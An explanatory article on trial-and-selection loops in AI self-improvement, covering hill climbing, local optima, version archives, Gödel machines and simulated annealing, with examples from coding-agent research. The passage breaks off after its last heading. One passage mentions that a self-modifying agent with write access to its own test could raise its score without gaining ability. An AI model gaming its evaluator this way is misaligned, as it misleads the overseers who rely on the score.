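# Hill climbing in AI self-improvement, and the case for keeping old versions

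## How an AI system improves itself by trial and selection

A self-improving AI system changes some part of itself and keeps the change if it passes a check. The changed system then makes the next change. Computer scientists call this recursive self-improvement. Most working examples built around language models use trial and selection. The system makes a change without knowing whether it will help, measures the result, and keeps some versions and discards others.

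A system that keeps only its best version so far can reach a point where no single change helps, even though it could reach a much better version by going through a worse one. One remedy is to store older versions so that the system can go back and branch from them. This takes money and computing time, and it is not always worth it.

### The loop

One round of improvement has four steps. First, the system picks a version to start from. A version is one complete state of whatever is being improved, such as one copy of a program's code. Second, a proposer suggests a change to that version. The proposer may be a process that makes random edits, a separate language model, or the system itself. Third, the system tests the changed copy. Fourth, it applies a rule to decide what to keep.

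Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of the field, write the last three steps as functions applied in order. P takes the current system Aₜ and generates a candidate, F returns the candidate together with feedback on it, and R uses that pair and the current system to settle where the next round starts:

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

Here t is the round number. The formula includes the step of picking a version only when the system stores more than one.

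R varies widely between systems. Some of the methods that Zhou and colleagues reviewed store new notes in an agent's memory without any performance test. Designer-RSI replays old cases and admits a change if at least one case improves and none gets worse. Ecdysis keeps a candidate only when its total training score beats that of the current version. For systems that write software, the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded tasks, and the score is the share of tasks a version solves.

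### What changes and what stays fixed

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. To fix a bug, it needs a surrounding program that gives it the files, runs the commands it outputs and returns the results. The model and this surrounding program (prompts, tools, workflow) form a coding agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own surrounding program. The model inside it is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set during training) do not change during the run. Retraining the model would have taken far more computing power, so they left it for later work. Other systems do update weights. SEAL, for example, writes its own training material and learns from it.

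One change from that run shows that a useful edit can look modest. It improved the agent's file-editing tool and left the model's weights unchanged. The first version of the agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file. To change one line in a thousand-line file, the model had to write out all thousand lines again and risked damaging any of them. A later version could view a chosen range of lines. A still later version replaced the overwrite command with string replacement. The model supplies the exact old text and the new text, and the tool swaps them if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file alone.

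A second language model, OpenAI's o1, proposed the changes. It read the agent's code and the log of a task the agent had failed, and described one general improvement in a software change request. The agent then made that change to its own code.

Such a system can't change some of its own parts. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents may edit prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the number of calls to the model. They may not change the evaluator, the task data, the model itself, the number of rounds or, outside one preliminary experiment, the rule for picking which version to change next. These limits keep runs comparable. They also guard against score gaming, which means raising the score without gaining the ability it is meant to measure, as an agent could do in a single edit if it had write access to its own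 test.

So much is held fixed that this process may be only partly *self*-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and points out that a system can produce better agents round after round while its improver stays the same. The defining question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. Coding agents partly meet this test, because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task. An agent that has gained the ability to replace strings can use it the next time it edits itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a higher coding score goes with a better ability to self-modify, which is plausible for coding agents but much less so for agents that do other work,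 such as writing poetry.

### Hill climbing, local optima and archives

A version's parent is the version it came from. Its ancestors are the versions further back, and its lineage is the whole chain from the first version onward. The line-range version is an ancestor of the string-replacement version above. This is visible in the code, where the string-replacement edit modifies the tool as the line-range edit had left it.

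The simplest rule for running the loop is hill climbing, or the keep-best rule. The system always changes the best version so far, and replaces it only when the new one scores higher. It needs to store only one version, and the best score never falls. UC Irvine's lecture slides *chap 4 Local Search* compare hill climbing to looking for the top of Everest in thick fog with amnesia. The fog hides everything beyond the next step, so a climber who only walks uphill stops on the first summit, however low. Because of the amnesia, the climber can't go back to try a fork passed earlier.

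This kind of stopping point is called a local optimum. No change the proposer can make will improve the version, although better versions exist that would take larger changes to reach. Whether a version is a local optimum therefore depends partly on the proposer. One that can rewrite three files at once may find an improvement that one limited to changing a single line cannot.

An archive stores earlier versions, any of which the system may change again. It is meant to keep stepping stones, which are versions that are not the best when the system finds them but lead to a better one later.

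### The Gödel machine

Self-improvement can avoid this risk, at least in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical machine that rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired its design.

The machine starts with two programs, one that interacts with the outside world, perhaps rather badly, and one that searches for proofs. The proof search starts from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, the resources each operation uses, and the goal. The goal is a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

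The proof searcher looks for a piece of rewriting code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, together with a proof of the following "target theorem" about it:

u(run *switchprog* now) > u(leave the software as it is and keep searching)

Once it has the proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

A hill climber compares a new version with the current one, whereas the Gödel machine compares a rewrite with the current software plus everything that software would go on to find, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose the present code would earn 80 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life if it never changed, and a candidate rewrite would earn 100. A hill climber takes the rewrite. But if further search would find something worth 130, after accounting for the extra search, then waiting is worth 130 and the inequality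 is false. A machine reasoning soundly from true axioms cannot prove a false inequality, so it keeps looking. The left-hand side also includes later improvements, so if the first rewrite would leave the way open to the better one, that counts in favor of switching now.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that can be written down formally, assuming the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine changes itself on the basis of a proof of the target theorem, starting that change is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Schmidhuber therefore writes "no local maxima!" in his abstract. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already compares the change with every alternative. That comparison also accounts for later damage, since a rewrite that led to ruinous changes would have a low utility from the start.

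"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the machine's searcher, its resources and what its axioms allow it to prove, so the machine need not become the best program possible. The theorem covers only changes that the machine proves useful, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find such a proof.

The first obstacle is finding axioms that are both true and rich enough to support a proof. A machine with a consistent but mistaken description of its world could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. For an agent built on a language model, it is hard to see where adequate axioms would come from. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a new testing tool to explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine does not rely on proof. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, even if it looks like an obvious gain. A tool tuned for one setup may confuse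 the agent in another.

Even with good axioms, a machine would miss some improvements. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore real improvements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts this. He also discusses Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. On the most extreme reading, only trivial improvements would be provable. He considers this irrelevant to a machine that meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) addresses self-improvement more directly, with limits on verifying the relation between an agent and a proposed modification of it.

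A Gödel machine also has a subtler problem with verifying its successor's reasoning. If the rewritten machine still contains a proof searcher, it will go on acting on proofs. The current machine therefore has to reason about whether those proofs will be reliable before it can value the rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states that a self-modifying machine cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it used before the modification. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the same problem under the name "Löbian obstacle", after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The problem suggests that proofs may be scarce for the most interesting rewrites, those that leave a proof-driven self-improver running, though it does not refute Schmidhuber's theorem.

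The search can also take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among "proof techniques", programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share in proportion to its prior probability. If some technique would reach a proof in a given number of steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of that number, where the constant is roughly one divided by the technique's probability. For a technique twenty instructions long, with ten equally likely choices for each instruction, the constant is about 10²⁰. The machine may later prove that a faster searcher is worth having, but the slow initial searcher has to find that proof. Some proofs are easy, though. Showing that it is worth doubling the speed of a subroutine may not require calculating either utility exactly.

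*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the guarantee to language models through a self-improvement program that it aligns with the Gödel machine. The restated guarantee still covers only self-changes made through a certified proof.

### When test scores replace proof

The practical alternative is to build the new version and test it. Schmidhuber used this approach in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify its own way of learning, and periodically undid changes that had not increased the rate of reward over the learner's lifetime. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method only measured whether past changes had been useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine returns to measurement, using benchmark scores to evaluate new versions.

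Testing needs no axioms about the model, and it works on changes whose effects nobody could derive in advance. But the comparison is uncertain. A score comes from a limited number of tasks, and a language model's answers vary, so a version can win by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system that accepts a change only with a statistical certificate of improvement and divides the allowed risk of error across the whole run. The paper presents this guarantee as weaker than a proof, and stricter checking either misses more improvements or requires more testing.

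More importantly, a benchmark run measures only what a version can do today, not what later improvements it would make possible or what the system might have found by taking a different path.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a web search tool to find papers from a given range of dates. Its requests keep failing. The agent checks its logs, finds that they leave out the request parameters, and edits its logging code to record them. The searches still fail, so the score doesn't change. On the next run, though, the agent can see from the new logs that the tool rejects the date format, and can fix it. A rule that keeps only versions with a higher score would have discarded the logging edit before the agent could make this repair.

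In a Gödel machine, the value of the logging edit would include the repair it leads to, and the machine could accept the edit if it could prove that value. A better statistical test of the benchmark score would not help, because it would only confirm with more confidence that the score had not changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own design "may get stuck in a local optimum" because it relies on empirical evidence, so it keeps an archive of versions instead of developing a single one.

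## Why keeping only the best version can stop progress

Even an agent with three optional features can get stuck at a local optimum, and it has few enough versions to check by hand.

### An agent with three optional features

Suppose a coding agent can have any combination of three features. Feature A writes every failed test to a file. Feature B reads that file and tries the failed parts again. Feature C submits the first answer that runs, which saves time. A and B together help a great deal, but either one alone wastes effort, because B needs the file that A writes and nothing else uses that file. C alone helps a little, but it usually makes the agent submit its answer before A and B can do any good.

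The table gives hypothetical scores for all eight versions. Each round adds or removes one feature.

| Features | Score | Scores one change away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | A 17%, B 18%, C 24% |
| A | 17% | none 20%, A+B 35%, A+C 21% |
| B | 18% | none 20%, A+B 35%, B+C 22% |
| C | 24% | none 20%, A+C 21%, B+C 22% |
| A+B | 35% | A 17%, B 18%, A+B+C 23% |
| A+C | 21% | A 17%, C 24%, A+B+C 23% |
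| B+C | 22% | B 18%, C 24%, A+B+C 23% |
| A+B+C | 23% | A+B 35%, A+C 21%, B+C 22% |

Under the keep-best rule, a system that starts with no features, at 20%, will accept only C as its first change. Adding A gives 17% and adding B gives 18%, so it rejects both. Adding C gives 24%, so it keeps C. From there, removing C gives 20%, adding A gives 21% and adding B gives 22%. The system rejects all three changes and stays at 24% however long it runs.

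The outcome depends on the starting version, not on the order of the proposals. An agent that started with all three features would have only one uphill move, removing C, which would raise its score from 23% to 35%.

The keep-latest rule avoids the standstill because the system always changes the most recent working version, whether or not it scored better than its parent. If the proposer picks one of the three features at random each round and adds or removes it, the system moves through all eight versions and reaches A+B after nine rounds on average. It then has to change A+B in the next round, and the score drops from 35% to 17%, 18% or 23%. Over a long run, the system spends an eighth of its time at each version, so its average score is 22.5%, lower than the 24% at which the keep-best system stopped. The operator could save a copy of A+B, but the system would not build on it.

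With an archive, a run could go like this:

1. The system adds C to the original version and scores 24%.
2. It adds A to the 24% version and scores 21%.
3. It goes back to the original version, adds A and scores 17%, the lowest score in the table. An archive that stores every working version keeps this one too.
4. It picks the 17% version as the parent, adds B and scores 35%.

The 20% version produced the 17% version, which produced the best version at 35%, so the 17% version was a stepping stone. The 35% version then stays in the archive whatever the system tries next. The archive makes this route possible, but the system could spend many rounds on other parents before it picks the weakest one.

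Keep-best and archive search are closely related. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), the general rule is to pick the next parent from the K highest-scoring programs so far, and hill climbing is the case K = 1. In the three-feature example, K = 2 is enough to reach 35%. With C in first place at 24%, the system can keep B+C (22%) in second place, replace it with A+B+C (23%), and then remove C to get the 35% version.

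### How far one change can reach

The 24% version is a local optimum only because each round changes just one feature. If a round could change two, the system could add A and B together at the start and reach 35% at once. But if it added C first, it would still get stuck. Two changes from C lead to A alone (17%), B alone (18%) or all three features (23%), all of which score below 24%. To go directly from 24% to 35%, a round would have to make three changes: remove C, add A and add B.

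Allowing large changes does not make the right one likely. A common random proposer flips each of n features with probability 1/n, where flipping means adding a missing feature or removing a present one. It therefore changes one feature per round on average, but any combination is possible. To make one particular triple change and nothing else, it has to flip three given features and leave the other n − 3 alone. The probability of this in any one round is

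p = (1/n)³ × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻³

and the average wait is 1/p rounds. With three features, that is 27 rounds. With 100 features, p is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the average wait is about 2.7 million rounds. A particular single change would take about 270 rounds and a particular double change about 27,000, because each further feature multiplies the wait by n − 1, or 99. If each test takes five minutes, 2.7 million rounds take 25 years.

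A language model can read the agent's code instead of flipping features at random. It can work out that a file of failed tests is useful only if something reads it, and write A and B in a single edit, which may reduce a wait of thousands of rounds to one. But what the model learned in training also narrows the search. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) describes a language model's reach as the region of versions it proposes with more than negligible probability, and argues that this region is small and conventional because it reflects the model's training data. If the region contains only one peak, hill climbing will find it. A higher peak outside the region makes no difference, because the model will hardly ever propose a version there.

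Two of Li's experiments illustrate this. In one, a language model adjusted the settings for training a small sentiment classifier. In the second round, all three runs raised the effective learning rate and, to compensate, strengthened two protections against overfitting. Changing these settings together added 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In the other experiment, the language model adjusted 16 settings of an image classifier under the keep-best rule. Two of the three runs ended with the same values for all 16 settings and scored 85.8% on held-out images, which weren't used to choose what to keep. The third run kept the original training algorithm and finished at 84.1%, slightly below its starting score of 84.5%. The loop stopped after two failed rounds in a row, with at most three attempts in each, so the third run may have reached a local optimum or may just have stopped too early.

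### Peaks, plateaus and deceptive slopes

The version with only C is on a peak, since every version one change away scores lower. On a plateau, the versions one change away score the same. Suppose A alone and B alone each scored 20%, like the agent with no features. A system that requires a strictly higher score would still reject both, although neither lowers the score. A system that accepts ties could add A and then B. The logging edit described earlier was a step across a plateau, because it left the score unchanged and made the date repair possible.

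Coarse tests also create plateaus. On a benchmark of 50 pass-or-fail tasks, the score changes in steps of two percentage points. A real improvement that doesn't turn any failure into a pass leaves the score unchanged, so a strict keep-best system discards it.

Accepting ties would not help at 24%, because the best neighbor is two points lower. Other methods, such as simulated annealing, sometimes accept a worse version.

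A slope is deceptive if the score rises along it while leading away from the best region. The agent with no features is two changes away from A+B, and adding C raises its score but makes that distance three. A longer slope would do more damage. If there were ten features like C, each worth a point or two and each interfering with A and B, a keep-best system would add all ten. Its score would climb steadily, and it would end up twelve changes away from A+B. With 100 possible features and the random proposer described above, the average wait for a direct jump to A+B would grow from about 27,000 rounds at the bottom of the slope to more than 10²⁴ at the top.

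Rising scores don't show whether hill climbing is heading toward the best solution or toward a worse one where it will get stuck, because scores rise in both cases. If it is heading toward the worse one, a more efficient search will only get stuck sooner.

### When the version makes its own changes

The proposer in the three-feature example stays the same. Each version of a self-improving agent writes the changes to itself, so each edit it keeps can affect which edits it can produce next. Sometimes this helps, as with the string-replacement tool.

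It can also do lasting harm. Suppose feature C also applies when the agent works on its own code. The agent now accepts the first edit that runs, and it may never write A and B together, although the original agent could have. Its score has risen from 20% to 24%, but it has become worse at improving itself. Every descendant has the same problem until some edit removes C, and a keep-best system rejects that edit because it lowers the score by four points.

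When a self-improving system accepts a bad change, it may also become worse at proposing later changes, whereas in ordinary hill climbing the proposer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues discard any new agent that can no longer edit a codebase, but an agent that has only become worse at editing can still pass this check.

The benchmark score may not reveal the decline, since it measures a different job. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave their agent at most 300 seconds for each benchmark problem. Editing its own code could take it about an hour. They also ranked agents by more than their success rate. Their utility for an agent that finishes within the time limit is

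U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and any cost above $10 counts as $10. An agent that runs out of time gets half the utility. Under this formula, saving one minute per problem adds 0.05, as much as raising the benchmark score by ten percentage points. That is a sensible trade for someone who wants a fast, cheap coding agent. But an agent can reach the top of the ranking by becoming quicker at short tasks, and then it is the one that spends an hour redesigning its successor.

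### Keep-best loops in practice

Robeyns and colleagues ran this design as a keep-best loop. In each round, their system tests the newest agent, then has the agent with the highest utility so far edit its own code to produce the next one. The system stores all earlier agents and their results, which the current agent can search for ideas. But only the best agent can produce the next one, so an agent like the 17% version would stay on file and never produce a new agent.

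The run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. One of its tests was a random set of 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that human reviewers had checked. The score on this set rose from 17% to 53%, but not steadily. It reached 38% in round 4, and the next four agents all scored lower. It reached 47% in round 9, and the next four agents again scored lower, before it rose to 53% in round 14. Someone watching in round 8 could easily have concluded that the system had reached its limit. Some of the variation is probably luck, because a score near 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

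The run also shows a benefit of the keep-best rule. The agent from round 13 scored only 27%, so the system went back to a better one. A keep-latest system would have built the next agent on the round 13 agent.

The agent proposing the changes caused more trouble than the rule for choosing which version to keep. Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get the agent to propose new and interesting ideas. Its later ideas were often variations on its early ones. If a run began with poor suggestions, such as a fixation on caching open files, later suggestions often got worse too. This happened even though the failed agents were kept on file as examples of what to avoid.

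A second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, produced little improvement. The first agent averaged 76% across the two tests. It could hand questions to o3-mini, a model that on its own scored 87% in mathematics and 79% in science at its high-effort setting. A simpler agent that relied more on o3-mini might have done better, but none emerged during the run. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps the agent added to its program interrupted the model's own reasoning.

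AIDE, a system that writes machine-learning programs, shows how a search can stall. It uses the same greedy rule to improve the programs it writes, though it doesn't edit its own code. It starts with five drafts, then chooses at random between repairing a broken program and improving a working one. When it chooses to improve one, it always picks the best program so far. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, built a tool that displays these programs as a tree, and used it to study runs of 30 programs each on a contest to predict house prices. In one run, program 22 was the best so far, and the next seven attempts to improve it all failed. The machine-learning scientists using the tool concluded that AIDE could get trapped at a local optimum.

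The code suggests another explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the programs after removing differences that don't affect what a program does, such as comments and variable names, and found that the seven attempts were functionally identical. AIDE had in effect tested one change seven times, which is little evidence of what a different change would have achieved. Program 22 may also not have been much of a peak, since all the errors from program 16 onward lay between 0.121 and 0.124, and Wang and colleagues caution that such small differences may mean nothing.

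These two explanations call for different fixes. If program 22 was a real peak, AIDE needed to start from another program. Its tree still held all the earlier ones, but the greedy rule never chose them for improvement while program 22 was in the lead. If the proposer was repeating itself, AIDE needed an instruction to try something new. The scientists proposed both fixes. They began choosing parents at random, favoring better programs, and reported better solutions in some applications.

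*Autoresearch*, by the researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a particularly simple keep-best loop. A coding agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and its training code. The agent trains the model for five minutes, then "checks if the result improved, keeps or discards, and repeats". It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. This is automated AI research but not strictly self-improvement, because the agent improves another model and doesn't change its own program. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, offers a similar loop, Autoloop, for any goal that a command can measure as a number.

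The five-minute limit makes autoresearch's experiments comparable. It also means the loop would discard a change that slows learning at first but produces a better model after an hour.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, tested autoresearch and five other search strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Each run had 100 steps, and all the strategies used the same language model and code editor. Autoresearch kept a change only if it strictly improved the validation score. On one task, which involved learning from unlabeled images, it gained only 0.003 of the range from the worst possible score to the best. Each of the other five strategies gained at least 0.066, so larger improvements were possible. Zou and colleagues argue that greedy search tends to stall where most small changes fail, because it immediately discards every candidate that isn't better.

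Such stalls were not typical, and autoresearch's average gain over all 18 tasks nearly matched the best strategy's. On average, it found its best version at step 91 of 100, later than any other strategy did. Only about a fifth of its gain came in the second half of a run, but in most runs it was still finding small improvements near the end.

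## Escaping a local optimum without keeping old versions

When a climb stalls, there are older remedies that use fewer resources to try before building an archive. They let the system make bigger changes, start again or sometimes accept a worse version, and they need only one or two stored versions. Each fails on some kinds of problem.

### Bigger changes and fresh starts

The most direct remedy is to change more in each round. If the random proposer flips each of 100 features with probability 3/100 instead of 1/100, a particular set of three changes takes about 710,000 rounds to find instead of about 2.7 million. But a particular single change then takes about 680 rounds instead of 270, because most proposals also alter something else. Since larger changes slow down ordinary climbing, it makes sense to save them for when the score has stopped rising. They still fail when the better version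 is many changes away.

A random restart abandons the current version and climbs again from a different starting point. The system returns the best result of all its climbs. If each climb reaches the best peak with probability p, then k climbs reach it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the average number of climbs needed is 1/p. In the three-feature example, a climb from a randomly chosen version ends at 35% half the time, so two climbs are enough on average. If p is 1%, the average is 100 climbs, and a system that has made 100 climbs still has a 37% chance of having missed the peak. Restarts do badly when a long deceptive slope leads almost every climb to the same poor peak.

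Restarting a climb is awkward with coding agents. Randomly generated code doesn't run, so every climb has to begin from much the same first version, and two climbs differ only if the proposer suggests different changes. Each climb can also cost thousands of dollars, as it did for Robeyns and colleagues.

Iterated local search keeps more of the progress. It makes one large random change, a "kick", to the stuck version and climbs again from there. For a coding agent, a kick could mean deleting two of its tools and letting it rebuild them. The system climbs back to the same peak if the kick is too small, and a kick that is too large amounts to a random restart.

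Several independent climbs can also run side by side. This uses the same total budget as running them one after another, but finishes sooner. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four agents that split the same budget and never saw each other's work. On a programming-contest problem, the best score from the four agents was on average 21% higher than the single agent's. On a task that involved training a small language model, the four agents did no better than the single agent. Splitting the budget is a bad idea if one climb needs most of it, and it doesn't stop the separate climbs from stalling. On the contest problem, the four agents' best score rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget.

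### Accepting a worse version

Simulated annealing always accepts a better version and sometimes accepts a worse one. It accepts a loss with probability

P = exp(−loss / T)

where T is called the temperature. T starts high, so the system moves around freely, and then falls until the system behaves like a hill climber. The operator should save a copy of the best version, since the current one may be worse.

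Li used this rule in an experiment on classifying breast tumors. The score was the share of 114 validation cases that a set of rules classified correctly, and T started at 0.054. A new set of rules that got one more case wrong scored 1/114, or about 0.0088, lower, so the system accepted it with probability exp(−0.0088/0.054) ≈ 0.85. For a loss of five cases, the probability was 0.44. T shrank by 30% each round, and by round seven the probability of accepting a one-case loss had fallen to 0.25.

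Annealing requires extra tests, and someone has to choose the starting temperature and how fast it falls. In *Diversified Late Acceptance Search*, Namazi, Sanderson and colleagues (2018) call annealing and similar methods "quite finicky", because good settings often differ from one problem to the next. A system that can run only a few dozen rounds has few available for tuning these settings.

Late acceptance has just one setting, the history length L. The system accepts a new version if it scores at least as well as the current one, or better than the version that was current L rounds ago. If L is 5, the current version scores 41% and the version from five rounds ago scored 35%, the system would accept a new version at 38%. It needs to store only the last L scores, not the versions themselves. *A goal-driven ruin and recreate heuristic for the 2D variable-sized bin packing* (2025) uses late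 acceptance partly because the rule depends only on which of two scores is better. Annealing also depends on the size of the difference, so its temperature has to suit the scale of the scores.

Late acceptance stops working during a long stall. If the system stays at its best score for L rounds, every score in the history becomes that score, and the system then rejects every worse version, as a hill climber would. Namazi and colleagues observed this on a route-planning problem with 1,817 cities. Even with L set to 50,000, the system behaved like a hill climber in 41% of its steps. A longer history makes this less likely but slows the climb. Their variant compares new versions with the worst score in the history and avoids overwriting bad scores during a stall. With L set to only 5, it produced routes 2.5% longer than the best known route, compared with 4.1% for ordinary late acceptance.

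A self-improving agent might run for 15 to 100 rounds, so the history length L can't be more than a handful. A few failures in a row would then fill the history with one score, and late acceptance would stop helping just when the agent got stuck.

A related rule, delayed acceptance, keeps a hill climber from taking the first small gain it finds. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) applied it to a system that writes short programs from examples of inputs and correct outputs. An ordinary hill climber could raise its score by adding a special case for one example after another, until the program reached its limit of 32 instructions. Such a program would rarely work on new inputs.

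Under delayed acceptance, the system uses a fixed number of tests to explore programs that score at or above a threshold. It then accepts the best program it found, and that program's score becomes the new threshold. Rosin found that the accepted programs tended to generalize and to lead to further progress. The system solved a benchmark problem that earlier methods had not. But the procedure allowed up to a billion tests per run on the hardest problems, which is infeasible when testing one agent takes minutes.

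### Wide valleys and deep valleys

A valley is a stretch of worse versions between two peaks. Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, proved how long two kinds of search take to cross one. In their model, the score falls by d₁ over ℓ₁ single changes, then rises by a larger amount, d₂, over the next ℓ₂ changes, so the second peak is higher than the first.

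A keep-best system has to jump over the valley in a single round. If it flips each of n features with probability 1/n, its expected waiting time grows in proportion to

n^w, where w = ℓ₁ + ⌈d₁ℓ₂/d₂⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The exponent w is the number of changes between the first peak and the nearest version on the far side of the valley that scores at least as well. With 1,000 features, widening the valley from three changes to six raises the wait from about a billion rounds to about a billion billion. Deepening the valley lengthens the wait only if it also moves that version further away.

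The other search is the Metropolis algorithm, which is simulated annealing at a constant temperature. It changes one feature at a time and walks through the valley. Its expected time grows roughly as

n × exp(d₁/T)

plus a smaller term for climbing the far side. (The proved upper and lower bounds multiply the exponent by 1 + 1/ℓ₁ and 1 − 1/ℓ₁.) If the valley's depth goes from five times the temperature to ten times, the wait grows about 150-fold.

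Valley width limits a system that never accepts a worse version, and it also affects the Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes accepts one and is limited mainly by depth. The theorem requires the average loss per step to be at least some fixed fraction of T, because at higher temperatures the system would wander instead of climbing. A longer valley therefore requires a larger d₁/T, even if the valley is shallow, so the wait still grows exponentially with ℓ₁, though much more slowly than n^w.

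A jump is therefore the better way to cross a deep, narrow valley. If an agent changes the format of its log file, for example, every tool that reads the file breaks until the agent updates that tool. Repairing the tools one by one would mean accepting a large drop in the score first. Changing the format and the tools in a single edit avoids the drop. Annealing is better suited to a series of small losses.

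Even then, annealing may not be the faster method. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) studied a problem that looks ideal for it. The score rises with each correct feature, drops once, then rises again until the best version, so the system has to accept only one loss. Yet even at the best possible temperature, the Metropolis algorithm was slower on most forms of this problem than a keep-best system that sometimes makes larger jumps.

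The reason is that the system easily undoes the step it has just taken. Suppose there are 100 features and the score drops after 90 are correct. When 91 are correct, 91 of the 100 possible single changes spoil a correct feature and take the system back to the peak. The system always accepts such a change because the peak scores higher. The other nine changes lead forward. In the valleys that Oliveto and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, steps forward and backward are equally likely. Doerr and colleagues describe those valleys as essentially one-dimensional and warn against drawing general lessons from them.

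Accepting losses does help on some problems. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) studies a problem with many local optima, each only two changes away from a better version. It proves that a broad class of keep-best systems needs at least on the order of n³ tests, and that the Metropolis algorithm is significantly faster. Doerr and colleagues put the speedup at roughly a factor of n.

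### When a language model proposes the changes

These theorems assume a proposer that can't read what it is changing. A language model can read it, so the number of changes between two peaks is a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one to the other. Getting there depends on whether the model proposes the necessary edit.

Li tested whether annealing and parallel search still help in this case. Claude Opus 4.6 read the results of each test and proposed the next change. Li used greedy acceptance (the keep-best rule with early stopping) on all four tasks, but tried annealing on only two and three parallel searches on only one. Each setting had three runs.

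| Task | Start | Greedy | Annealing | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for classifying breast tumors | 86.0% | 95.9% | 94.1% | Not tested |
| Settings for an image classifier | 84.5% | 85.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Settings for fine-tuning a sentiment classifier | 89.5% | 92.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Settings for an income classifier (AUC) | 0.9297 | 0.9314 | 0.9313 | 0.9313 |

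The results are averages on held-out data. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the income task, greedy acceptance needed about 13 evaluations, annealing about 28 and parallel search about 33. On the tumor task, greedy acceptance stopped after 3.3 rounds on average and annealing after 6.7. Most of the improvement came in the first round of each run.

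Li attributes this to the narrow range of solutions the model proposes, which contains only one peak and so gives annealing no valley to cross. The income runs are consistent with this explanation, since they all ended with similar settings, such as decision trees five to seven levels deep, even when each parallel search was told to explore something different. CMA-ES, a classical optimizer that uses its successful candidates to guide where it searches next, found a solution with trees eight levels deep, unlike anything the language-model runs proposed. That solution scored 0.9317 after 50 evaluations, the same as the best greedy run.

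The information given to the model about each task mattered more than the acceptance rule. In another test on the income data, the model received only its ten best earlier settings and their scores, without the detailed diagnostics. It never corrected for one income group being three times as large as the other, and it averaged 0.9303.

The comparison with annealing is fairly weak evidence. Li estimates that three runs per setting can't detect differences below about 0.005, and on the income task every method was within 0.0025 of the default settings. The experiment shows that the extra evaluations produced no visible gain, but it doesn't show that greedy acceptance finds better solutions. On the tumor task, the difference of 1.8 percentage points is about two of the 114 test cases.

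Annealing also had little time to explore. On the income task, the probability of accepting a typical loss fell from 0.85 in the first round to under 2% in the tenth. Annealing had looked better in preliminary experiments, but those used test data to decide what to accept. Li attributes that advantage to its extra rounds, which gave it more chances to select for the test set.

The tasks are also far from self-improvement. Three of them tune 8 to 16 settings, and all four use public datasets that the model may have seen in training. The study has a single author, and it didn't test an archive. Most importantly, the proposer never changed, because finding better rules for classifying tumors doesn't improve Claude's ability to write rules.

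A language model also doesn't always know enough to make up for a simple search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used Karpathy's autoresearch setup to tune a small language model. When all the methods chose from the same fixed range of settings, CMA-ES and other classical optimizers consistently beat the language-model agents. A hybrid that showed CMA-ES's internal state to a language model did best.

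### The narrow range of a language model's proposals

If the one peak within the model's reach is too low, the narrow range of its proposals becomes the main obstacle.

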